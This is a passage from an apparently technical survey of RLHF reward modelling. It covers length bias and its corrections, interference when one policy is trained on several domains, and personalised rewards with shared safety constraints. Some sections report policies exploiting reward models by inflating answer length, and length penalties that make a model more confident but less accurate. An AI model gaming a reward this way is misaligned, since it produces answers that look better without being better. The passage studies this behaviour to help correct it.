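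Reward models turn this slight tendency to favour longer answers into a strong one. Among eight answers to the same prompt, the average correlation between length and reward was 0.72 on WebGPT, 0.55 on Stack and 0.67 on RLCD. Singhal and colleagues followed individual pairs through training and found that the reward models still had low confidence on most of them. Where confidence was high, the models had usually scored the longer answer higher, and most of their high-confidence mistakes came from favouring the longer answer.

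The policy then gains reward by writing longer answers. PPO raised the average answer from 100 to 230 tokens on WebGPT, from 203 to 257 on Stack and from 59 to 94 on RLCD. When Singhal and colleagues compared only answers of similar length, 2%, 53% and 27% of the improvement in reward remained. Training keeps moving the policy towards whatever scores higher until something else, such as the KL penalty, holds it back, so a 56% preference for longer answers in the data does not limit the policy to writing long answers 56% of the time.

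Singhal and colleagues also replaced the reward model with a formula that looks only at length:

R(y) = 1 − | length of y / L − 1 |

L is the target length, set at 156 tokens for WebGPT. A 156-token answer scores 1 and a 78-token answer scores 0.5, regardless of content. The table shows win rates against the supervised model that training started from, so 50% means no improvement.

| Dataset | PPO with the reward model | PPO with length alone | Longest of eight samples, no PPO |
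|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 58% | 56% | 48% |
| Stack | 58% | 59% | 57% |
| RLCD | 63% | 64% | 52% |

Rewarding length alone produced nearly all of the gain from the learned reward. The policies were 7-billion-parameter Llama models. The judges were OpenAI models that simulated human annotators, and these judges may themselves favour long answers. That bias can't explain the whole gain, because on WebGPT and RLCD the longest of eight samples was longer than the length-trained policy's answers but won less often. Removing the KL penalty also made answers longer on RLCD and cut the win rate from 64% to 51%. Singhal and colleagues suggest that the penalty discourages repetition, so the policy has to fill the extra space with description.

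Length inflation continues in newer models. In *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026), ordinary GRPO doubled the average length of Qwen3-8B's answers on a chat benchmark, from 1,171 to 2,343 tokens. A version with a rescaled reward raised the benchmark score from 77.2 to 92.8 and left the average length almost unchanged at 1,178 tokens, so better scores do not require longer answers.

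Some newer reward models are instead biased against long answers. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models on school mathematics problems in *One Bias After Another*. Each model compared a wrong answer with a correct one, and then with the same correct answer padded from about 171 words to about 477. An older model chose the correct answer far more often once it was padded. Several leading models chose it less often, although their developers had curated the training data to remove the preference for long answers.

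### A word limit in the prompt

Many requests do not reveal how long the answer should be. "Give me information about Coco Gauff" could call for a few sentences on a phone or several pages in a document. Length-instruction fine-tuning (LIFT), which researchers at Meta and New York University present in *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024), supplies the missing information by adding a maximum number of words to the prompt. It rebuilds an existing set of preference pairs as follows:

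1. Discard any pair whose answers differ by fewer than ten words.
2. Copy each remaining pair with a limit ten words above the longer answer. Both answers meet this limit, so the original winner still wins.
3. Make a second copy with a limit drawn at random between the two lengths. The longer answer breaks this limit and loses, even if annotators preferred it.

Suppose annotators preferred a 180-word explanation of the Git command to a 20-word answer. The explanation still wins with a limit of 190 words, but the short answer wins if the limit is 100. As with MO-ODPO's weights, the policy has to use the limit to tell which ranking applies.

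The researchers started with 3,200 human-ranked pairs, discarded 223, and made 5,954 new pairs from the other 2,977. The preferred answer was the longer one in 1,894 of the originals, so the rule should reverse that many choices. The paper gives 1,083 reversals, but this is its count of pairs in which the preferred answer was already shorter. The researchers then applied DPO offline to the original and new pairs together, so that the model would also learn to answer prompts without a limit.

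The test used 802 AlpacaEval prompts, each with an added length limit. The limit was the length of the shortest answer to that prompt from any of three strong models of the time. The table shows how often models exceeded the limit.

| Starting model | Before training | After standard DPO | After LIFT with DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B, base | 62.6% | 65.8% | 7.1% |
| Llama 2 70B, chat | 28.2% | 15.1% | 2.7% |
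| Llama 3 8B, base | 71.6% | 58.1% | 6.1% |
| Llama 3 8B, instruct | 7.0% | 7.1% | 3.1% |

GPT-4 Turbo exceeded the length limit in 49.3% of cases, so general ability did not guarantee compliance. When the researchers cut every limit to a tenth of its original length, the LIFT version of the Llama 2 base model still exceeded fewer than 10% of them, while the standard DPO model exceeded almost all of them.

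For the same base model, LIFT raised the win rate from 4.6% to 13.6% under a rule that any answer over the length limit lost automatically. Among answers within the limit, the standard DPO model won about 13% and the LIFT model about 15%. Most of the gain therefore seems to come from obeying the limit, with little change in answer quality.

A length label does not correct length bias in answers to unlabelled requests, so someone still has to choose a default length. On ordinary AlpacaEval prompts, LIFT produced longer answers than standard DPO for both Llama 2 models and shorter ones for both Llama 3 models. The 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model, for example, averaged 242 words after LIFT and 218 after standard DPO.

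LIFT used the same sentence for every length limit and covered only maximums. Later models still follow some wordings less reliably than others. Zhan, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *When Verifiable Counts Depend on Wording*, asked for answers of exactly 5, 8, 10 or 12 words. In a comparison of nine models, 54.9% of answers had the right length when the instruction was to use "exactly" that many words. This fell to 36.7% when the number came at the end of a longer sentence, and to 33.8% when the instruction was to avoid any other number of words. An exact count is harder to meet than a maximum, but every version of the instruction set the same target, so that difficulty doesn't explain the differences between wordings.

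Reinforcement learning can improve this control. *LARFT* (2026) rewards the model for meeting length instructions and also trains it to identify the length of answers it has just written. Across four base models, this raised scores on three length benchmarks by an average of 20.92 points and lowered general ability by 1.45 points.

### Taking length out of the reward

LIFT makes length depend on the request. Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *ODIN*, instead try to stop length from affecting the reward at all. Their reward model has two outputs, one for quality and one for length, and training applies the Bradley–Terry loss to their sum. A second loss pushes the length output towards a high correlation with the number of tokens and the quality output towards none:

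| corr(quality score, length) | − corr(length score, length)

A third term keeps the two outputs from relying on the same internal features. After training the reward model, Chen and colleagues discard the length output and train the policy on the quality score.

The correlation between quality score and length fell to −0.03, while accuracy on held-out comparisons dropped only from 70.1% to 69.2%. Accuracy fell from 86.8% to 82.4% where annotators had preferred the longer answer. It rose from 39.3% to 45.4% where they had preferred the shorter one, but this is still worse than guessing. This may be because the loss measures correlation across answers to different prompts, which can be near zero even if the longer of two answers to the same prompt usually scores higher.

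Chen and colleagues compared 7-billion-parameter policies whose answers had similar average lengths. Both GPT-4 and a panel of eight students preferred the policies trained on ODIN's quality score to those trained on an ordinary reward model. But the method neither lets users control length nor teaches the policy when a short or long answer is suitable.

Suppressing length can also make the policy more confident and less accurate. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model using GRPO with a penalty for each token. The strongest penalty shortened answers from 204 to 170 tokens. It also raised the model's stated confidence from 0.80 to 0.84 and lowered its accuracy on TriviaQA, a test of factual questions, from 0.56 to 0.41. Training without the penalty caused neither change. Penalising length discourages hedging, and reward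 models tend to score unhedged answers higher. A word limit might have a similar effect, since caveats take up space, but the LIFT experiments did not measure confidence or factual accuracy.

Lamparth and colleagues also tested a published correction that estimates how reward varies with length and subtracts the trend. Across five reward models, it reduced the average size of the correlation between reward and length on AlpacaEval from 0.316 to 0.037 when they pooled all prompts. After the correction, however, the four newest models tended to score shorter answers higher within single prompts, and all five tended to score longer answers higher on mathematics problems. None of the 30 published works on reward bias that they surveyed reported enough evidence to show that a method had removed a bias without shifting it elsewhere.

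### Correcting the test score

Length bias also distorts the tests that developers use to compare policies. AlpacaEval compares each model's answers with those of a baseline, GPT-4 Turbo. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) reports that GPT-4 Turbo won 22.9% of comparisons with its own standard answers when told to be concise, and 64.3% when told to give as much detail as possible.

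Their correction estimates what the win rate would be if both answers had the same length. It fits a logistic regression to the judge's verdicts:

P(model beats baseline) = σ(model term + length term + instruction term)

The model term measures how good the model is compared with the baseline. The instruction term accounts for some requests being harder than others. The length term is φ · tanh(d), where φ is the estimated strength of the length effect for that model and d is the difference in length, in standard deviations. The tanh function levels off near 1, so very long answers gain little more than long ones. After fitting the formula, Dubois and colleagues set the length term to zero and recalculate the win rate.

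Suppose the model term is −0.4, the instruction term is 0 and φ is 1, and the model's answer is one standard deviation longer than the baseline's. The length term is tanh(1), or 0.76, so the model's predicted chance of winning is σ(0.36), or 59%. Without the length term, it is σ(−0.4), or 40%, so the model is favoured over the baseline only because its answer is longer.

With the correction, GPT-4 Turbo's win rate ranged only from 41.9% to 51.6% as the instruction changed from concise to detailed. The rank correlation with Chatbot Arena's human votes rose from 0.94 to 0.98 across 38 models, although the improvement is only weakly significant with so few models (p = 0.07).

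Correcting for length can change the size of a training gain. *AUTORULE* (Wang and Xiong, 2025) reports win rates for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model against its supervised version, with and without the correction. Before correction, the model won 82.2% of comparisons when trained with GRPO and 67.0% when trained with PPO. After correction, the figures were 72.7% and 66.3%, so GRPO's lead over PPO fell from 15.2 to 6.4 percentage points.

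Chatbot Arena applies a similar idea to people's votes. Its scores come from a Bradley–Terry regression with one coefficient for each model. *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena* (Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang) adds coefficients for length and for the numbers of headings, lists and bold passages. It measures the length difference as a share of the combined length, so 520 tokens against 500 counts as 0.02, while 40 against 20 counts as 0.33. Of these style factors, length had by far the largest effect. After this correction, GPT-4o mini and Grok-2 mini fell below most of the leading models, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B rose.

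LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* extends the method to emojis and emotional tone. By late October 2026, the style-controlled ranking was the default view of the text leaderboard, according to LLM Reference's *Chatbot Arena*.

### The limits of a correction

These corrections are observational. If a model writes more because it explains its reasoning, length and quality rise together, and the regression may attribute some of the quality to length. Li and colleagues acknowledge this problem and propose randomised trials. Length-controlled scores can also be manipulated. The LIFT researchers moved one model's corrected AlpacaEval win rate between 23% and 29% by changing only the word limit in the prompt.

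The effect of length also depends on the task. In August 2025, LMArena's *Leaderboard Changelog* reported that style affected votes differently in search than in ordinary chat. LMArena therefore returned the search leaderboard to uncorrected Bradley–Terry scores while it studied the difference.

A corrected score does not show whether each answer was the right length for its reader. Suppose half the questions in a test come from chat users, for whom 60 words would be ideal, and half from analysts who need 800-word reports. If a model always writes 430 words, its average length is right, but its answers are far too long for the chat users and far too short for the analysts. If the baseline also always writes 430 words, the length term is zero for every question and the correction changes nothing. A tester could detect the fault by stating the required length with each question, if someone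 knows what the reader needs.

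## Training one model on several domains at once

Labels for length, safety or domain change which answer gets the higher score. Even with these labels, one policy may not be able to learn to score well in every domain, because training for one domain changes parameters that the others also use. A reward model that scores several kinds of data has a similar problem.

### Reward models on unfamiliar data

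*When In-Distribution Gains Fail* (Le, Cao and colleagues, 2026) trains reward models on one preference dataset and tests them on others. It uses three helpfulness datasets and three harmlessness datasets. Models trained on helpfulness data were tested only on helpfulness data, and likewise for harmlessness. The paper mainly studies weak-to-strong training, in which a small model labels data for a larger one, but it also trains 8-billion-parameter Llama and Qwen models on the original labels. The table shows how often these Llama models chose the preferred answer on the helpfulness datasets.

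| Training data | Tested on HelpSteer3 | Tested on Anthropic Helpful | Tested on UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer3 | 79.3% | 61.0% | 73.5% |
| Anthropic Helpful | 67.8% | 72.6% | 71.5% |
| UltraFeedback | 71.3% | 64.7% | 77.3% |

Across both model families and all six datasets, a reward model trained on a different dataset from the test scored an average of 5.2 points lower than one trained on the same dataset. The gap averaged 8.4 points for helpfulness but only 2.0 for harmlessness, where some models trained on a different dataset scored higher than those trained on the same one. A Llama model trained on RAIL, a dataset about responsible AI, chose the preferred answer in 96.5% of the pairs in PKU-SafeRLHF, another safety dataset, compared with 89.3% for the model trained on PKU-SafeRLHF itself.

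The datasets differ in several ways, and Le and colleagues could not separate the effects of these differences. Preferred answers average 389 tokens in HelpSteer3 and 56 in Anthropic Helpful. Several people graded each HelpSteer3 pair, while UltraFeedback's preferences come from GPT-4. "Helpfulness" therefore covers several standards, and a conditional reward model with one label for all three datasets would still pool them. This supports the suspicion that InternLM2's system prompts helped partly by identifying each dataset's labelling habits.

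Labels written by a small model widened the gap by a further 1.15 points. Le and colleagues reduced this increase to 0.23 points with a penalty that keeps the reward model's internal representations close to those of the pretrained model. The other 5.2 points of the gap remained, so most of the loss came from the change of dataset rather than poor labels.

None of this shows that training on several datasets together is harmful, because each reward model was trained on only one. Bai and colleagues' large reward models performed well with mixed data.

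### How one domain's update can undo another's

For the policy, Yu, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Harmony in Diversity*, write the training objective as a weighted sum over domains. With two domains, training maximises

J(θ) = α₁ · (average of R₁) + α₂ · (average of R₂),

where θ stands for the policy's parameters and R₁ is the first domain's reward, averaged over the policy's answers to that domain's prompts. The weights α₁ and α₂ add up to 1 and set how often each domain comes up. Every prompt goes to its own domain's reward, so nobody has to guess which standard applies.

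The gradient of a domain's reward is the direction in which a small change to the parameters raises that reward fastest. Suppose a policy has two parameters, and the gradient is (2, 1) for mathematics and (−3, 1) for chat. A small update changes a domain's reward in proportion to the dot product of the update and that domain's gradient, which gives the figures below.

| Update | Change to the parameters | Effect on mathematics | Effect on chat |
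|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics alone | (2, 1) | +5 | −5 |
| Chat alone | (−3, 1) | −5 | +10 |
| Both added together | (−1, 2) | 0 | +5 |
| Both after gradient surgery | (−0.5, 3.5) | +2.5 | +5 |

If the chat update follows the mathematics update, it cancels the whole gain in mathematics. If training adds the two updates together, mathematics does not improve and chat improves half as much as it would alone. This can happen even when both rewards are perfectly accurate and each scores only answers from its own domain. The conflict arises because the two domains share parameters, so a better label on the reward would not remove it.

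Gradient surgery, in the last row, is one remedy. When the dot product of two gradients is negative, the method removes from each gradient the part that opposes the other. For mathematics this gives

(2, 1) − (−5/10) · (−3, 1) = (0.5, 1.5),

and for chat it gives (−1, 2). Their sum improves both domains.

Dot products can also be positive, which means training in one domain helps another. Yu, Luo and colleagues measured these interactions across mathematics, code, science, tool use and safety. Helpful and harmful interactions were both sizeable, but they nearly cancelled out in the average. Their training method uses both kinds, and its average score was 1.05 points higher than single-domain training's. Merely separating the domains would lose the benefit of the helpful interactions.

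### Three studies of mixed training

Three studies measured the effects of training one model on several domains at once, and their results conflict. Cai, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing General-Purpose Reasoning Models with Modular Gradient Surgery*, trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B on mathematics, chat and instruction following. *To Mix or To Merge* (2026) covers mathematics, coding, science, instruction following and tool use with Qwen3-4B. Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *One Step, One Lead*, trained several Qwen3 models on mathematics, code, instruction following and chat.

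All three studies used versions of GRPO and gave each domain its own reward. The table shows scores out of 100 for plain mixed training. The first two studies compare the mixed policy with specialists, each trained on a single domain. The third study's figures compare it with the same model before reinforcement learning, which is easier to beat.

| Study and model | Test | Compared with | Its score | Mixed training |
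|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cai, Liang and colleagues, Qwen2.5-7B | Mathematics | Specialist | 61.3 | 58.9 |
| Cai, Liang and colleagues, Qwen2.5-7B | Chat | Specialist | 47.9 | 38.0 |
| *To Mix or To Merge*, Qwen3-4B | Mathematics (AIME 2024) | Specialist | 77.7 | 81.2 |
| *To Mix or To Merge*, Qwen3-4B | Coding (LiveCodeBench v5) | Specialist | 65.0 | 63.2 |
| *To Mix or To Merge*, Qwen3-4B | Tool use (BFCL v3) | Specialist | 59.1 | 60.7 |
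| Lin and colleagues, Qwen3-30B-A3B | Code | Before training | 33.1 | 26.0 |
| Lin and colleagues, Qwen3-30B-A3B | Chat | Before training | 63.9 | 69.0 |
| Lin and colleagues, Qwen3-8B-Base | Code | Before training | 17.5 | 21.2 |
| Lin and colleagues, Qwen3-8B-Base | Chat | Before training | 44.7 | 62.8 |

Cai, Liang and colleagues also trained on the domains in sequence. Qwen scored 38.3 for chat when mathematics came first and 41.0 when chat came first, both well below the chat specialist's 47.9. Its mathematics score dropped by only about one point in either order. One reason may be that training on mathematics made the policy's choice of words more predictable, while training on chat made it more varied. A policy already trained on mathematics would then have had fewer kinds of chat answer to try.

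Nearly all of the drop in Qwen's chat average came from one of the three chat tests, length-controlled AlpacaEval, where the mixed policy scored 26.2 against the specialist's 57.2. The mixed policy scored higher than the specialist on WildBench (47.1 against 44.7) and slightly lower on creative writing (40.7 against 41.7). When the mixture also included instruction following, Qwen's chat average rose to 49.3, above the specialist's. Llama's chat average fell from 29.2 for the specialist to 23.4 with two domains and 22.9 with three. The study had no specialist in instruction following, so its results don't show whether mixing harmed that skill.

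In *To Mix or To Merge*, the mixed policy beat the relevant specialist on six of nine tests. Its largest shortfall was 2.3 points, on a coding test. Some specialists also did well outside their own domain. The mathematics specialist scored 58.5 on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, compared with 53.8 for the science specialist.

Lin and colleagues found that the effect of mixed training depends on the model. On the 30-billion-parameter Qwen3, it lowered the code score by seven points and raised the mathematics and chat scores. On the 8-billion-parameter base model, it raised scores in all four domains. They also compared mixed training with single-domain training on Qwen3-4B and found clear gaps in mathematics, chat and instruction following, and a smaller one in code.

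### Whether gradient conflict predicts the damage

Cai, Liang and colleagues attribute the interference in mixed training to conflicting gradients. Their method, modular gradient surgery, applies the projection separately to each part of the network, such as one layer's attention block, so that a conflict in one part does not change the updates to the others. In the two-domain mixture, it raised Qwen's chat score from 38.0 to 50.6 and its mathematics score from 58.9 to 60.0. With three domains, it raised Qwen's overall average only from 44.6 to 45.0.

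Training on several domains at once also failed to help one of the models that Lin and colleagues trained. The 8-billion-parameter model's average over the four domains fell from 35.1 to 32.7, and its code score dropped from 21.2 to 8.8. The 30-billion-parameter model's average rose from 43.0 to 45.6.

Lin and colleagues tested the explanation directly in 32 small experiments. In each, they updated a model once on mathematics and then once on chat, and measured how much the second update lowered the probability of held-out mathematics answers. If gradient conflict caused the damage, stronger conflict should have come with larger drops. The rank correlation was −0.19 for the whole gradient and −0.22 when they measured conflict within separate parts of the network.

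A measure taken from the actual updates did better. It is based on tokens that the first update made less probable and the second made more probable again. This reversal had a correlation of 0.40 with the damage, though the 95% interval runs from 0.05 to 0.69. The experiments used two prompts for each update and changed only about 2.5% of the parameters, so they are weak evidence about a full training run. They suggest that comparing gradients at a single point can miss harm that builds up from one step to the next.

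The OSOL training method gives one domain extra weight at each step. It also slightly lowers the training signal for tokens in that domain whose probability fell in the previous step, which discourages a rebound. OSOL raised the larger model's average from 43.0 to 48.2. The smaller model averaged 37.4 with OSOL and 37.0 with ordinary GRPO plus a small KL penalty, so the much simpler method gave most of the benefit.

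### Open-ended chat as an explanation

*To Mix or To Merge* found the least interference of the three studies, and it used only rewards that a program can check. The other two included open-ended chat, scored by a learned reward model. Chat may cause interference because it rewards varied, expansive answers, whereas mathematics rewards a single correct result. Cai, Liang and colleagues observed opposite effects on variety, which is consistent with this explanation.

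Several results do not fit this explanation. The clearest loss on the 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 was in code, which a program can check, while chat improved. The 8-billion-parameter model improved in every domain when chat was in the mixture. Adding instruction following to mathematics and chat removed Qwen2.5's shortfall in chat, although a third domain should have caused more conflict.

Training on one checkable domain can also lower performance on another, so chat is not the only source of harm. In *CARE-RL*, Zhang, Wu and Lu (2026) trained Qwen3-4B on one domain at a time and found small changes in the others. Training on mathematics lowered instruction following by 1.1 points, and training on instruction following lowered mathematics by 0.8. Training on chat lowered mathematics by 1.9 points but raised instruction following by 2.0.

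The studies also differ in their starting points. The Qwen3-4B model in *To Mix or To Merge* had already undergone supervised fine-tuning on 14 million examples, about 31% of them chat, before reinforcement learning began. Cai, Liang and colleagues started from base models with no such stage, so the models had to learn basic conversation during reinforcement learning as well as improve at it. A model that already has all the skills may need smaller changes, which would make one domain less likely to interfere with another. A direct test would add chat to the five checkable domains and keep everything else the same. Until someone runs it, chat may help explain the difference in results, but the starting model is at least as plausible an explanation.

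### CARE-RL: a protocol for each prompt and limits on updates

Zhang, Wu and Lu address poor rewards and interference between domains separately. For poor rewards, they use a reward model that writes an evaluation protocol for each open-ended prompt. For a short story, it lists aspects such as coherence and style, then judges the answer as a whole. For a travel plan, it writes separate requirements, such as staying within the budget, and checks each one. It uses the same protocol for every answer to a prompt, so the scores are comparable.

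Like DeepSeek-GRM, this reward model writes its own criteria. It learned from 10,000 judgements by a larger model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro. On RM-Bench it chose the correct answer 81.8% of the time, compared with 74.1% when it always used separate requirements and 69.5% when it always judged the answer as a whole.

The second remedy applies during training, which covers instruction following, then chat, then mathematics. After each stage, the method finds the main directions in which each layer's parameters changed. In every later update, it multiplies the component along these directions by 1.2 and the component against them by 0.2, and leaves the rest unchanged.

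In the two-parameter example, suppose that an earlier stage of mathematics training had moved the parameters along (2, 1). The chat update (−3, 1) then splits into (−2, −1), which is opposite to that direction, and (−1, 2), which is at right angles to it. Shrinking the first component to a fifth of its size changes the update to (−1.4, 1.8). This reduces the harm to mathematics from 5 to 1 and the gain in chat from 10 to 6.

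| Training of Qwen3-4B | Mathematics | Chat | Instruction following |
|---|---|---|---|
| After the first stage, instruction following | 52.7 | 36.8 | 38.6 |
| After all three stages, neither remedy | 62.3 | 42.1 | 36.7 |
| After all three stages, prompt-level protocols only | 62.0 | 45.0 | 37.0 |
| After all three stages, limits on updates only | 63.5 | 43.5 | 37.5 |
| After all three stages, both remedies | 62.9 | 46.9 | 38.1 |

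Without either remedy, the policy lost 1.9 points of instruction following over the two later stages. The better reward added 2.9 points to chat but recovered only 0.3 of the 1.9 points. Combining it with limits on the updates recovered 1.4. A reward that fits each prompt more closely can therefore improve the domain it scores while earlier skills remain at risk, because it doesn't protect the parameters that hold them. The differences in instruction following are small enough to be noise, particularly as the training used a single random seed.

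Protecting earlier domains more strongly, by removing every component along or against the earlier directions, cut the average loss on those domains to 0.4 points, compared with 0.7 for the standard settings. It also lowered the overall score from 50.7 to 48.7 because it blocked updates that would have helped.

The results on the other model, Qwen2.5-7B, are less reliable. One sequential baseline has chat scores of 35.7, 35.4 and 43.9. Cai, Liang and colleagues report the same three numbers in the same order, but the second and third are for different benchmarks.

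### Separate rewards in large models

Developers of large models also give each domain its own reward. Intern-S1, a 2025 model from the laboratory behind InternLM2, trains a single policy on more than 1,000 tasks at once with a "mixture of rewards". Rules and verifiers score tasks with checkable answers, and a learned reward model scores open-ended ones. InternLM2 instead used one reward model with system prompts.

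Developers differ on whether the policy should learn the domains together. According to *To Mix or To Merge*, the developers of DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 trained on all the domains jointly, while those of GLM-4.5 and MiMo-V2-Flash trained specialists first and then combined them. Cai, Liang and colleagues describe DeepSeek-V3.2 as a hybrid that was distilled from specialists and then trained on a mix of domains.

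Distillation trains one student model to imitate several specialists. In the version that worked best in *To Mix or To Merge*, the student writes an answer and learns to match the token probabilities of the specialist for that domain. The student averaged 61.6 over the nine tests, compared with 61.2 for mixed training. Merging the specialists by simply averaging their parameters reached only 53.7, although more careful merging methods reached about 61. Mixed training took 58% of the computing time needed to train the specialists and distil them.

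The mixed policy matched the distilled student on ordinary tests but was much worse at checking its own reasoning, a skill that none of the rewards measured. The researchers gave each model its own reasoning and answers and asked it to judge whether the answers were correct. The starting model was right 83.3% of the time, the distilled student 81.0% and the mixed policy 58.1%. The policy had lost much of this ability even though every domain had its own checkable reward.

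## Differences between people who share a label

A domain label identifies the kind of task, not the person who asked. Suppose two people each ask for a one-sentence metaphor about time, and both requests are correctly labelled "creative writing", "brief" and "harmless". Both see two answers, one comparing time to a river and the other to a pickpocket. The first person likes the familiar river image and the second is tired of it, so they rank the answers in opposite orders.

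If 51% of the people who share these labels prefer the river, a conditional reward model learns to put the river ahead by only 0.04. The model is still combining conflicting preferences within the label, and with more answers its scores would again tend to follow the Borda count. *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* (Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues, 2025) uses the same split to show why this is a problem. A policy that always gives the majority's answer disappoints the other 49% of people every time, while one that gives each answer as often as people prefer it disappoints everyone about half the time. Only a policy that takes account of who is asking can satisfy both groups.

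### Fitting a reward to one person

Barreto and colleagues write the reward for a person h as a weighted sum:

r_h(x, y) = w₁ · φ₁(x, y) + w₂ · φ₂(x, y) + … + w_d · φ_d(x, y)

Each φ is a feature of the answer, computed by a shared network, and the weights w are specific to person h. MO-ODPO also adds up weighted scores, but its developers name the objectives and the user sets the weights. Here, the features and weights are both learned from comparisons, so nobody has to describe their preferences.

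Suppose there are two features, with values of 0.9 and 0.2 for the river and 0.3 and 0.8 for the pickpocket.

| Person | Weights | River's score | Pickpocket's score | Chance of choosing the river |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2 and 1 | 2.0 | 1.4 | 65% |
| Second | 1 and 3 | 1.5 | 2.7 | 23% |

Training has two stages. The first fits the features and the raters' weights together, using ordinary comparisons with an anonymous ID for each rater. In the second, a new person ranks a few pairs of answers. The features stay frozen and only that person's weights change, so this stage is a simple logistic regression.

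To test the method, Barreto and colleagues invented users who liked or disliked each of 13 measurable properties of an answer, such as length or share of adverbs. They trained a reward model with 2 billion parameters and 32 learned features on the choices of 60 such users, then adapted it to 500 new ones. The pooled reward model correctly predicted 62.6% of the new users' choices.

| Comparisons from each new user | Accuracy with personal weights |
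|---|---|
| 1 | 54.8% |
| 5 | 58.9% |
| 10 | 70.5% |
| 30 | 76.6% |
| 90 | 79.0% |

The personal reward was worse than the pooled one with five or fewer comparisons, because many combinations of 13 likes and dislikes can explain so few choices. With ten comparisons, the personal reward was better.

When Barreto and colleagues refitted only the last layer of the finished pooled model to each new user, ten comparisons gave 62.9% accuracy, almost no improvement. A developer who discards the rater IDs before training therefore can't expect to recover individual tastes by adjusting the last layer later. Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4o predicted a user's preferences no better than chance when given ten of that user's choices in the prompt. The user profiles that GPT-4 Turbo inferred in the study by Pitis and colleagues were more useful, perhaps because those users' tastes were easier to put into words.

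The invented users suit the method unusually well because they never contradict themselves and their preferences are weighted sums, as the method assumes. In a second test, which used existing reward models as the users, the method matched or beat the pooled model in most cases. But Barreto and colleagues had first removed the pairs on which two or fewer of these models disagreed with the majority, where personal weights help least.

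They also used the personal reward only to choose among up to 40 ready-made answers, without training a policy. Its choices beat the pooled model's more often as the number of answers grew. In online RLHF, the policy would also need the weights as an input, as in MO-ODPO, but with 32 weights instead of two.

Their theory also applies to data collection. If the set of raters is fixed, some error can remain however many comparisons each rater makes, because those raters may not represent everyone. For a fixed budget, their bound on the error is lowest when as many raters as possible each make one comparison. If everyone agrees, a model that ignores who the rater is often does better, since it has less to learn.

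### How much personalisation gains and costs

*When Personalization Meets Reality* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2025) compared eight methods on three datasets with very different levels of disagreement. The last column shows how often the majority's choice matched each user's own.

| Dataset | Users | Pairs with any disagreement | Pairs where at least 30% dissent | Match with the majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
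| P-SOUPS | 6 invented personas | 100% | 98% | 51–59% |
| Reddit TL;DR | 5 human annotators | 49% | 27% | 81–87% |
| Personal-LLM | 8 reward models | 87% | 16% | 33–93% |

Where users disagreed strongly, the best and worst methods differed in accuracy by up to 36%, though this is not the gain over a pooled reward model. On TL;DR, the only dataset with real people, nearly all the methods performed about equally well, including the pooled model. The majority's choice already matched each annotator more than 80% of the time, and people are not perfectly consistent, so there was little room for improvement.

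Training a separate reward model for each user was a strong baseline. The best method, which learns a vector for each user alongside a shared general preference, beat it by up to 6%. Placing a user ID before the prompt is the method closest to InternLM2's system prompts. Reward models trained this way failed to learn the conflicting preferences in P-SOUPS, even with more data. An ID carries no information about what the user wants, so the reward model has to learn the ID's meaning entirely from comparisons.

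Averages can hide poor results for the people who most need personalisation. One Personal-LLM user agreed with the majority's choice only 33% of the time. The pooled reward model failed for this user, the separate model succeeded, and the method with the best average succeeded only partly.

Dong and colleagues tried a method that learns in advance how to adapt to new users from a few examples. With 30 to 300 comparisons, it performed almost as well as separate reward models trained on a full dataset. Using the reward model of the most similar existing user was barely better than pooling. This counts against very coarse grouping, although a close match was unlikely with so few existing users.

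Fine-tuning a reward model on individual users' preferences can also make it worse at judging safety and reasoning. When Dong and colleagues did this to a model that already judged both well, its accuracy in those areas on RewardBench fell by up to 20%. The losses occurred after fine-tuning on P-SOUPS and Personal-LLM, while fine-tuning on TL;DR caused little change. P-SOUPS varies only expertise, informativeness and style, so its comparisons would do little to preserve the model's judgement of safety. The test covered only reward models, so it doesn't show how much safety or reasoning performance a policy trained on them would lose.

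### Inferring the user while keeping a shared safety rule

One response to this cost is to let goals vary between people but hold safety constant. Lin and Brown (2026), in *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences*, assume that each person's reward has two parts:

reward = personal part, which depends on a hidden variable z + shared part

The shared part is a large penalty for unsafe behaviour and zero otherwise. If the penalty outweighs every possible personal gain, everyone ranks safe behaviour above unsafe behaviour. With unlimited data, even a pooled reward model then learns the same ranking.

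However, the pooled model also learns the majority's goals. Lin and Brown prove that once one group supplies a large enough share of the comparisons, the pooled ranking is identical to that group's. With three possible answers, the threshold is two thirds under their formula. Adding the pooled model's reward to a new task would push the policy towards the majority's goals as well as towards safety.

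Their method avoids adding the rewards together:

1. An encoder reads a batch of comparisons from one unnamed person and infers a value for z.
2. A low-level policy learns to behave as a person with that z would prefer.
3. For a new task, a high-level policy chooses which z to use at each step and learns only from the task's reward.

Every available behaviour comes from people who avoid unsafe actions, so combinations of these behaviours should be safe too. The data needs no safety labels, but the comparisons must still be grouped by person.

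Across six simulated control tasks, such as running within a speed limit, training on the task reward alone gave a baseline safety cost of 1.00. Two versions of the method reduced the safety cost to 0.03 and 0.02, while earning 93% and 92% of the task reward of a system that knew the true safety rule. A comparison method that learned from separate safety judgements did slightly better, with a safety cost of 0.01 and 104% of that system's reward. Explicit safety labels were therefore still useful where they were available.

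The evidence for language models is limited. In a toy test with one question and three types of answer, 80% of the preference data came from one user and 20% from another. The method reduced the safety cost from 0.24 to zero, but it also reduced the task reward from 0.95 to 0.75. In the control tasks, randomly reversing some preferences weakened safety much more than task performance. This is a concern for data like HH-RLHF, where annotators often disagree and may have different ideas of what is harmful.

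### Loss of variety in answers to one prompt

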